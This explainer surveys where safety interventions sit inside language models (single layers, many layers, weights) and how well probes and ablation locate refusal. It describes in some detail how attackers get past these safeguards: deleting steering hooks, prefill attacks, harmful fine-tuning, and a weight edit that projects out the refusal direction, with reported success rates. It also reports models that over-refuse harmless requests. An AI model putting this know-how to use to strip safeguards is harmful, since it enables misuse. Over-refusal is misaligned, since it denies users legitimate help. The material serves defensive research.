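# Where in a language model to place a safety intervention: one layer, many layers or the weights

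## The possible sites and what an attacker can reach

A safety intervention inside a large language model changes the model's computation so that it gives less help with harmful requests. Some interventions make the model refuse. Circuit breakers scramble the computation behind a harmful answer, and unlearning tries to remove the dangerous knowledge. An intervention's site is where it acts, which can be the numbers passing through one layer of the network, those passing through many layers, or the weights, the parameters that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. The site affects how well the intervention works and who can undo it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can change any part of the model, while a user of a hosted chatbot can change almost nothing inside it.

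### How a change travels through the layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block, made up of several heads working in parallel, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP block then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and runs again with that token added to the text.

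Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another through what they add to it. In symbols,

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

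where h(l) is a token's residual stream as it enters layer l, and f_l(h(l)) is everything that layer l adds. This is a simplification. The attention block also reads the streams of earlier tokens, and the MLP block reads the stream after attention has written to it. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes those two steps out separately.

Now suppose a developer adds a vector v to the stream as it enters layer k. The stream entering the next layer is then

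h(k) + v + f_k(h(k) + v)

The vector v is still there, because the layer only adds to what it receives. But layer k has worked from a different input, so its own contribution has changed as well. The same goes for every layer after it. If Δ_l stands for the change in what layer l adds, the total change at the end of a network with layers 0 to L−1 is

v + Δ_k + Δ_(k+1) + … + Δ_(L−1)

Suppose an edit adds 4 units along some direction. If the later layers respond by adding 2 more, the total shift is 6. If they subtract 3, the shift is 1, and if they subtract 4, there is no net shift in that direction. The outcome depends on the trained weights, so only experiments can determine it for a given model.

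There is some evidence that later layers cancel what earlier layers write. Information persists in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads read information and write its negative, perhaps to free up limited space. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* identified specific components in a four-layer model that write information and others that remove it. This shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much it matters in a large model with 96 layers.

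Because the layers run in order, an edit at layer k cannot change what the lower layers have already computed for the same token. It can still affect later tokens through attention in the layers above k and through the words the model generates.

### What the word "site" covers

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations (the model's internal vectors) at run time, usually scaled by a strength α, so that h(l) becomes h(l) + αv. It requires choosing how deep in the network to intervene and, separately, at how many layers. Layer 14 is past the middle of a 26-layer model but well short of the middle of a 36-layer one, so two papers that both report steering "at layer 14" may have intervened at quite different relative depths. Akar built vectors at four layers of each model, favoring the middle and later part of the network. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, these were layers 10, 14, 18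 and 22.

A developer can also choose which component to edit, either the whole residual stream or only what one block or attention head contributes to it. *LocUS* (2026) confines steering to a small set of heads and, within each head, to the part of the space that aligns with the target concept. The choice of component can change the result even when the steering method stays the same. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) compared steering inside the attention block with steering at the MLP output, on a benchmark of writing software tests. Steering at the MLP output worked at moderate strengths, but steering inside the attention block could be stronger before the output degraded. The model was small and the task was unrelated to safety, so the ranking may well not carry over to safety interventions in larger models.

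Steering methods can differ in the token positions they modify, which is easy to overlook. Akar describes two well-known methods, Activation Addition, which adds its vector at one token position, and Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds it at every position during generation. The position where a researcher reads activations to compute the vector can also differ from the positions where the researcher adds it.

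The last choice is whether to change activations or weights. Activation steering modifies the activations and leaves the parameters unchanged. The remaining layers then process the modified state to produce the next token (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). A weight-level intervention changes the parameters by direct editing or training, so it applies on every run without an extra step at inference time.

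Training often uses a low-rank adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable values, less than 2% of the matrix's 16.8 million. The correction has the same shape as W, so a developer can add it to W before release and ship a single set of weights.

With training methods, "the layer" can mean a target layer or a trained layer. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is computed from activations at the target layers. The trained layers are those whose weights the method may change. For example, the defence in *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two kinds of prompt. Its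 loss measures their separation in the stream entering each target layer. The trained layers are those below the deepest target, with adapters on the matrices through which attention and MLP blocks write to the stream.

If the target layers are 8 and 12, counting from 0, the method trains adapters in layers 0 to 11. An adapter in layer 12 could not lower this loss, because the loss is measured on the stream entering that layer, which the layer's own output cannot change. Describing the method as acting "at layer 12" would therefore be accurate about the measurement but omit the weight changes in the twelve layers before it.

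Researchers looking for a site often use linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations at one place to predict whether a property is present, such as whether a statement is true. Inference-Time Intervention, another method in Akar's survey, trains a probe on every attention head, keeps the heads that best separate true from false answers, and steers only those. An accurate probe shows that the information is available at that place, but not that the model uses it there.

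Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-express an activation using many hidden units, only a few of which may be active at once. This constraint is meant to make each unit stand for something a person can recognise. Developers can also steer with these units, though Akar considers this harder to evaluate and sees no clear advantage for it in comparable settings.

### Attackers by what they can change

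*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into black-box, gray-box and white-box, largely by what they know about the model. Sorting them by what they can change is more useful for choosing where to intervene. The paper's gray-box attacker, for example, can retrain an unlearned model to bring knowledge back, which requires being able to alter the weights, not just knowing the architecture.

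| Access | Who has it | What the attacker can change directly | What happens to run-time steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Any user of a hosted model | The input tokens | It stays on |
| First words of the answer | Anyone running the model locally; users of hosted models that allow it | The input tokens and the opening tokens of the answer | It stays on if the provider runs the model |
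| Internal activations | Anyone running the model locally | Any layer, component or token position during a run | The attacker can remove or counteract it |
| Editing of weights | Anyone holding the weights | Any parameter, permanently | The attacker can remove it |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone holding the weights; customers of a fine-tuning service | Parameters, through training on chosen examples | It stays on in a provider's service; a holder of the weights can remove it |

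An attacker who can only write prompts cannot directly set an activation at layer 14, but can change it indirectly, because every activation depends on the input. Akar tested this by searching for strings of text that reproduce the effect of a steering vector. For a vector that makes the model answer in German, the text matched the effect almost perfectly. The match was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusal. The model avoided stock refusal phrases, but the strings succeeded only partially when measured with a stricter classifier of harmful answers. Finding the strings required access to the model's internals, but using them requires only a prompt.

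An attacker who can prefill the answer writes its first words, which the model would normally generate. Safety training often works by making a refusal likely at the start of the answer, so prefilling skips the point where a refusal is likely. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 prefilling strategies on 50 models whose weights anyone can download. They obtained harmful answers from all of them, often with success rates above 95%, and larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones. A provider can withhold prefilling access. According to Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, only some models support prefilling, and a request to prefill any other model returns an error.

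An attacker usually needs a copy of the weights to reach the remaining levels. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that users of a closed model can reach neither its weights nor its internal states. Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through an online service (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *TamperBench*). These customers change the weights without seeing them. The provider's steering code still runs on the fine-tuned model, but a steering vector computed on the old weights may no longer fit the new ones.

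Run-time steering is the easiest of these interventions to remove once an attacker has the weights. A hook, which is a short piece of code in the program that runs the model, adds the steering vector each time the computation passes a chosen layer. The hook isn't part of the weights, so an attacker can remove the steering by running the model with other software.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that safety tools external to the model are "trivial" to disable for users with access. Their example is filters on inputs and outputs, but a hook is external in the same sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists removing the code that prevents harmful uses as one way to strip safeguards from an open model.

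A developer can prevent an attacker from simply deleting the hook that adds a constant steering vector to the activations by moving the vector into the weights as a bias, a fixed term that a layer adds whatever its input. The attacker must then find the edit and reverse it, which is more work than leaving out a few lines of code, though perhaps not much more. Attackers can also use steering themselves. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes this as a tension for open models, since similar interventions can push the same model towards safer or disallowed behaviour. If the provider keeps control of the weights and the software that runs them, outsiders can neither delete a hook nor edit a parameter, so the provider can choose between the two sites based on how well each works.

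### Measuring whether an intervention worked

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Struppek and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if two automated judges both rate its helpfulness to the attacker at least 0.8 out of 1, and they report two rates. The first is for the single best strategy, and it was 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for several other large models. The second counts an attack as successful if any of the 23 strategies works on a request, and it approached 100% for nearly all of the large recent models they compared. The second rate is usually the relevant one for a defender, because an attacker can keep trying.

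A model that refuses everything will have a low attack success rate, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They typically test this with requests that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. They also measure capability loss, the drop in the model's score on general tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, to detect when a model has stopped being harmful only because it has lost its general abilities.

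Brugere and colleagues found both problems when they compared seven defences on eight models. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model while an adversary perturbs its activations, cut the harm score of the small Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model also refused 86% of harmless test requests. On a combined score that multiplies safety by response quality and retained capability, it got 0.087, against 0.376 for the undefended model. On Mistral-7B, the training method behind circuit breakers gave a harm score of 0.011, but only 62% of the responses were well-formed text. A multiple-choice exam can miss that failure because picking the letter of an answer takes no fluency. It helps to read or grade some free-form answers as well.

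An attacker also needs the model to stay capable. When Hossain and colleagues optimized a fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B only for harmfulness, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell from 59% to 18%. The model was willing to help with harmful requests but no longer capable enough to be much use. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered the score by at most a tenth of its original value. Even under that limit, the most harmful attack on each of their 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1.

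Tests of unlearning also need to be paired with tests of general ability, but they measure knowledge instead of compliance. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) takes the drop in accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, subtracts the drop in general ability, and scales the result so that 1 means perfect removal. The Gradient Difference method lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. It scored only 0.17 because the model's rating for open-ended conversation fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and that rating counts for half of the general ability measure.

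## Finding the layers where safety behaviour can be changed

A model with 32 layers has at least 32 places to intervene, and many more if a developer treats attention heads and token positions separately. To narrow the choice, researchers collect harmful and harmless prompts and measure how well the activations at each layer separate the two kinds. They then intervene at one layer at a time and compare the results with those of random interventions. The layer where harm is easiest to detect may not be the one where a change most affects the answer.

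### Searching layer by layer

The two sets of prompts should differ in harmfulness and in little else. If every harmful prompt asks for instructions and every harmless one asks for a fact, a probe can tell them apart without detecting harm. One experiment in *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) uses a well-matched pair. One prompt requests a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair authentication vulnerabilities, and the other requests one that teaches attackers to exploit them.

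The prompt sets also need to be large. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, fitted classifiers to ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions. They acknowledge that any linear classifier can separate the categories perfectly in that setting, so they treated the resulting directions only as candidates and relied on interventions for evidence.

The next step is to train a probe at each layer and score it on new prompts. A common score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC often fails to identify a single best layer. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) reports high probe accuracy across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct for many subcategories of harm. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that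 when several layers tie for the maximum score, the "best" one depends only on how the software breaks ties. Some researchers still choose a layer by AUROC. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, picked layer 15 this way and also used that layer's directions for steering.

Interventions test whether the model's behaviour depends on what the probe found. Researchers can steer along the probe's direction, skip a layer, copy in an activation from another prompt, or remove the direction. If w is a vector of length 1 along that direction, directional ablation replaces the activation h with

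h − (h·w)w

where h·w measures how far h extends along w. The model then generates answers, and the researcher counts refusals. Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so the same experiment should also use random directions of equal size, and random layers or heads.

Ablation can leave the information it targets in a model's activations. Jiang fitted a new probe to the ablated activations and found it as accurate as the old one. In one small network, accuracy was 0.987 before ablation and 0.988 after. Suppose a layer stores the same value y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and the first probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. Whether the model's behaviour changes depends on which coordinate the later layers use. Researchers often take a large drop in performance as proof that the model needed the information, and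 no drop as proof that it didn't, but both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information.

Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. In every pretrained model in the study, probe accuracy peaked several blocks after the damage from ablation did. These models had at most 410 million parameters and performed formal tasks such as counting brackets, so the gap may be different for refusal in a large model. Still, a developer who picks the layer where probes are most accurate risks intervening after the model has used the information.

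### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can also represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the markers that the chat format adds. They looked at cases where the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

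The activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept lay closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. So the activations grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's upcoming response at the second. In Llama 2, the directions that Zhao and colleagues extracted at the two positions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

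Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test of whether the directions did different things. They followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, the model answers "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

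The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses the request, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change that assessment, because "No" resembles a refusal and the refusal direction also pushed the model towards "No" when the request was harmful. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the refusal direction may have a shallow effect, making refusal words more likely.

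Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a follow-up method that trains the two signals to move together, so that a model that recognises harm is more likely to refuse.

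The separation that Zhao and colleagues found is between token positions, so it doesn't show which layers turn recognition into refusal. Li and Harris studied this in FlexiDepth, a version of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skips some of layers 17 to 32 for some tokens to save computation. Skipping layers made the model less safe. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 41.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 8.3% for the original model.

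A probe for harmful intent reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Li and Harris then had the model process the same prompt with and without a single later layer. The model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when layer 21 ran, but wrote it when that layer was skipped. For another prompt, running layer 20 turned a harmful answer into a refusal. The probe at layer 16 had strongly flagged both prompts.

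Such reversals were rare. In cases where two automated judges agreed, skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and restoring one skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. So computation after layer 16 can determine whether the model refuses, but a single layer seldom did, even in a model that was already skipping layers and may have been more fragile than the original.

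Across a whole set of prompts, the effect of restoring a single layer depended on its depth. When Li and Harris restored either layer 18 or 20 during prompt processing, the rate of harmful answers fell from 50% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its answer also had no effect, which suggests that this layer affects safety while the model processes the prompt.

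Layer 16 can also influence the response. Li and Harris copied the layer 16 activation at the last prompt token from a request about exploiting vulnerabilities into the run on a request about repairing them. The model began with a refusal-like sentence, then explained how developers could make the repairs. A random replacement of the same size did not produce that opening. The test used only one pair of prompts, but it shows that a layer can be readable and affect the answer without fully determining it.

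Li and Harris built SafeDepth on these findings. It trains a small router to choose which layers each token passes through, partly by testing which choices make a complete answer safe. On a set of human-written jailbreaks, it lowered the rate of unsafe answers from FlexiDepth's 55.4% to 25.3%, while false refusals on a separate test fell from 12% to 4%. SafeDepth recovered much of the safety lost by skipping layers, but the original model, which runs every layer, was still safer, giving unsafe answers to 9% of the same jailbreaks.

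### Comparing groups of layers

Where safety appears to be located also depends on the kind of intervention. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, compared two ways of making Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, answer harmful requests that it normally refused. The neuron-level test used classifiers to find individual activation values that predicted safety and set them to zero. The representation-level test shifted the whole activation towards the average for harmless prompts, by half the activation's length. They applied each method to all layers, then to one group of seven layers at a time. The table gives the attack success rates.

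| Layers changed | Neuron level | Representation level |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| Early (2–8) | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| Middle (12–18) | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| Late (22–28) | 0.4% | 54.8% |

Restricting the neuron-level method to the early group left it with 23% of its full effect, and restricting it to the late group left it with about 1%. The representation-level method kept 72%, 63% and 59% of its effect in the early, middle and late groups. (The text of the survey gives a range of 66.8% to 72%, which does not match its own table.)

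The neuron-level results suggest that refusal depends on many small contributions at different depths, more of them early than late. The three groups together account for only 19.2 of the 46.8 percentage points. The remaining 27.6 may come partly from the 11 layers outside the groups and partly from redundancy, where the model keeps refusing until enough of the contributing neurons are switched off. Zhao, Li and Sun favour the redundancy explanation.

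The representation-level results are weaker evidence of where refusal is produced. The residual stream carries a shift forward, so shifting activations in layers 22 to 28 could overwhelm a refusal signal that formed much earlier. The shift is also large, and the comparison of layer groups doesn't include a random shift of the same size as a control. If such a method succeeds in a late group, a developer can conclude that steering there can work, but not that the late layers produce refusal.

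Zhao, Li and Sun nevertheless conclude that safety mechanisms are concentrated in layers 2 to 12. Their main evidence comes from removing stretches of consecutive layers. Layer 2 appeared most often in the stretches whose removal made the model comply, and layers beyond 13 appeared very rarely. The model gave harmful answers to 92.8% of harmful prompts, but a prompt counted if removing any one of the many possible stretches produced such an answer. Removing an early layer also changes the input to every later layer, so the result may partly reflect general disruption. The evidence supports the view that early layers are necessary for refusal in this model, but later layers may be necessary too.

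### Different refusals at different depths

Refusal may not be a single behaviour. Khindkar and Povarova separated two components of it in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer model. One distinguishes harmful requests from neutral ones, and the other distinguishes neutral requests from questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). For each component, they switched off 250 sparse autoencoder units at layer 9, 20 or 31, then had a language model rate the answers for compliance from 0 to 5.

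Switching off the harmful-content component raised compliance with harmful requests by only 0.05 points at layer 9, but by 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. At layer 31, it also raised compliance with questions about the model itself by 0.65. Switching off the self-reference component raised compliance by 0.35 at layer 9 and by 0.20 at layers 20 and 31. The difference between these last figures is uncertain because the confidence interval at layer 20 includes zero.

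At layer 31, the intervention also changed how the model refused: it tended to give impersonal warnings that a request or chemical was dangerous, instead of saying that it could not provide instructions. The most relevant units at layer 9 responded to procedural ideas such as step-by-step guides, while those at layer 31 responded to apologies and safety warnings. This fits a progression in which earlier layers recognise content and later layers produce the language of a refusal. But Khindkar and Povarova tested only three of the 42 layers, with 10 to 20 prompts per category, so they cannot say where the transition happens.

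Changes in wording can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Switching off the self-reference component at layer 20 cut the refusal rate measured by a phrase-matching classifier from 100% to 35%. But the language-model judge classified most of the answers that no longer counted as refusals as evasive, and only 10% of all answers as neither refusals nor evasions. Switching off random units left the refusal rate unchanged.

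The best layer for removing a component may also be a poor place to add one. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction at layer 20 to prompts about the model itself. The model still usually refused, but its use of safety-related words rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions gave at most 2.16. At layer 31, where ablation still affected compliance, adding the direction at a strength of 1.5 made every answer degenerate text.

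### Whether localisation predicts the best place to edit

The strongest evidence against choosing a site by localisation comes from research on facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined causal tracing, a method for finding where a model carries a fact. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations at one layer, or a few adjacent ones, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

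(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

In one example, the probability of the correct answer was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring a layer raised the probability to 0.462, that layer's tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues compared this tracing score with the success of ROME, which overwrites a fact by editing an MLP weight matrix in one layer. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. If tracing identified the right place to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with higher scores. The correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

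Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others, so a model could store a fact at many layers even though it uses only some of them. They also tried erasing and amplifying facts, and the tracing score still added at most about 3 percentage points to the variation explained.

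Short factual sentences are very different from refusals, and Hase and colleagues warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. But Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, which is closer to a safety behaviour. In Alpaca-7B, another 2023 model, they used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads. Steering these heads with a simple vector improved truthfulness much more than steering random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five were as effective as the larger sets. None of those five had high probe accuracy.

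Probes may therefore be more useful for choosing where to add a fixed steering vector than for choosing where to train an edit, because training can adapt the edit to its layer. This adaptability probably also helps attackers, since someone who can train the weights may not need to find the layer the developer chose.

Later work found that how well localisation predicts edit success can vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that write by filling in hidden tokens instead of working from left to right. In LLaDA, causal tracing and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well beyond the layers that tracing had highlighted. Other localisation methods agreed with tracing in both models, so agreement between methods did not guarantee a good edit site.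 The researchers therefore measured edit success directly at different layers and token positions.

A developer can do the same for safety by using probes and ablations to pick candidate sites, then testing the planned intervention at each one. This takes a lot of compute, because trying 32 layers at five strengths means generating answers to both harmful and harmless prompts for 160 settings. The best of the 160 results will also look better than it really is, partly by luck, so the developer should measure the chosen site again on prompts not used to select it.

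## Steering refusal at one layer or at every layer

The best-known result about refusal came from a search of this kind, with candidates tested by intervention. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They added the direction at one layer but removed it at every layer, for a reason that matters when choosing where to intervene.

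### Computing the direction and choosing its layer

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat format places between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each layer l and each of these token positions i, they computed

r(i,l) = μ(i,l) − ν(i,l)

where μ is the mean activation on harmful instructions and ν is the mean on harmless ones. The length of r is the distance between the two means. A 32-layer model with five such tokens gives 160 candidate vectors.

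They chose among the candidates by intervening on 32 further prompts of each kind. To avoid generating full answers, they scored refusal by the log-odds that the answer would open with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". A score above zero means that such an opening is more likely than not. The winning candidate was the one whose removal produced the lowest score on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions:

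- Adding the vector had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero.
- Removing it had to leave the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector from the end of the network might work simply by blocking the words that open a refusal.

The best source layer, where the researchers read the refusal direction, varied widely in depth between models. Counting from 0, it was layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B (38% of the depth), layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2-70B (26%) and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen-72B (78%). The researchers still had to decide where to apply the direction.

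### Why ablation covers every layer

Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by adding r to the residual stream at every token position in the source layer. One layer is enough because the stream carries the vector to later layers. Gemma-7B then refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" removes refusal with directional ablation, h′ = h − r(r·h), where h is the activation and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The paper applies this to every token at every layer, both before and after the attention block's output is added. Ablating at a single layer would remove only what earlier layers had written along r. Later layers could write along r again, using information held in other directions or at other tokens.

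A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let r = (1, 0), so that the first coordinate is the refusal component, and let the second coordinate hold information about harm. Suppose a harmful prompt gives (3, 4) at some layer, and a later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first. Without any intervention, the stream ends at (5, 4). Ablating at the earlier layer gives

(3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4)

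but the later layer still adds 2, so the stream ends at (2, 4). Only another ablation after the later layer brings it back to (0, 4). The later layer has not reacted to the ablation here, since it adds the same 2 units as before. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one, could bring back even more.

Subtracting a fixed vector at one layer can still be enough to remove refusal. When Arditi and colleagues subtracted the original, unscaled r at its source layer in Llama-3-8B, the share of answers to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, the same as with ablation at every layer. In the example, subtracting 5 units at the earlier layer gives (−2, 4), and the later layer then adds 2 units, which gives (0, 4).

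The drawback of subtraction is that it also shifts harmless prompts. If a harmless prompt starts at (0, 0), subtraction moves it to (−5, 0), while ablation leaves it in place. Measurements on Llama-3-8B are consistent with this. Arditi and colleagues measured how badly the modified model predicted the unmodified model's own answers to harmless instructions. The loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction. Removing refusal therefore does not require an intervention at every layer, but ablating at every layer did less damage to ordinary text.

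### The same edit in the weights

Ablation at every layer is equivalent to a permanent change in the weights. Suppose a block adds Wt to the stream x, where W is its output matrix and t is the input to that matrix. Ablating r after this step gives

x + Wt − r(r·(x + Wt)) = [x − r(r·x)] + (W − rrᵀW)t

If every earlier contribution has had the same treatment, x has no component along r, and the expression in square brackets is just x. The result is x + W′t, where

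W′ = W − rrᵀW

Editing the weights so that they never write along r therefore gives the same model behavior as ablating r from each activation with a hook. For this to hold, the edit must project r out of everything that writes to the residual stream: the token embeddings, any positional embeddings, and the output matrices and any output biases of all attention and MLP blocks. In the two-dimensional example, the edit changes the later layer's contribution from (2, 0) to (0, 0). If the edit missed that layer, the layer would add the component along r back to the stream.

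The weight-edit attack requires a copy of the weights. Arditi and colleagues tested it on 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. The attack success rate was 79% on Qwen-7B and 23% on Llama-2-7B with its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Without that prompt, the rate on Llama-2-7B was 80%. The 80% figure is more relevant, because anyone who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt.

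The edited models kept most of their abilities. MMLU scores changed by at most two percentage points, but Qwen-7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some TruthfulQA questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, and a model that no longer refuses may well answer these differently.

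### More than one refusal direction

A small 2026 replication tested whether each layer needs its own direction. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer model, and again found that layer 12 was the best source for the direction. The first condition ablated the layer 12 direction at all 32 layers. The second ablated each layer's own direction at that layer, and the third did the same but skipped layer 12.

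All three conditions almost eliminated refusal, with attack success rates of 97%, 97% and 98% on 100 harmful requests. The average refusal scores differed more, at −3.67 for the single direction, −0.98 for the per-layer directions, and −0.96 when the ablation skipped layer 12. If these scores are log-odds, as in the original study, a response had about a 2.5% chance of opening with a refusal in the first condition and about a 27% chance in the other two. The model always generated the most likely next token, so a 27% chance of refusal would still usually lead to an answer.

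The gap may arise because ablating a single direction everywhere prevents any layer from writing along it. With per-layer directions, layer 5 can still write along the layer 12 direction, and the next ablation removes only the part that overlaps with its own direction. The third condition is weak evidence that layer 12 is unnecessary for refusal, because if neighbouring layers have similar directions, the ablation at layer 13 also removes much of what layer 12 wrote.

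A model may have more than one direction that mediates refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions with gradient-based optimisation instead of taking a difference of means. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they found multi-dimensional cones in which every direction can mediate refusal. A cone contains every weighted sum of a set of basic directions, provided no weight is negative, so a cone that contains r₁ and r₂ also contains 2r₁ + 0.5r₂.

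Refusal directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily separate mechanisms. The layers after an intervention are nonlinear, so removing one direction at an early layer can change how strongly the model uses another at a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues found that they had to account for both linear and nonlinear effects to identify distinct mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions computed for 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and refusals of requests that lack necessary details. The directions differed, with those for safety and content policy closer to one another than to the rest, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Ablation, however, left other refusal components in place. A possible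 explanation, based on sparse autoencoders, is that the refusals share a core set of units, while other units are specific to a category and shape the style of the refusal.

These findings are compatible with a single direction working well. Suppose refusal has two components at right angles, and an average harmful prompt activates both equally, as (2, 2). The difference in means then points along (1, 1), and ablating that direction removes both components. A prompt from another category might activate them as (3, 1). Ablation subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). If the model refuses when the sum of the components is high enough, it will now answer, because the sum is zero. If the first component alone can trigger a refusal, the remaining 1 may be enough.

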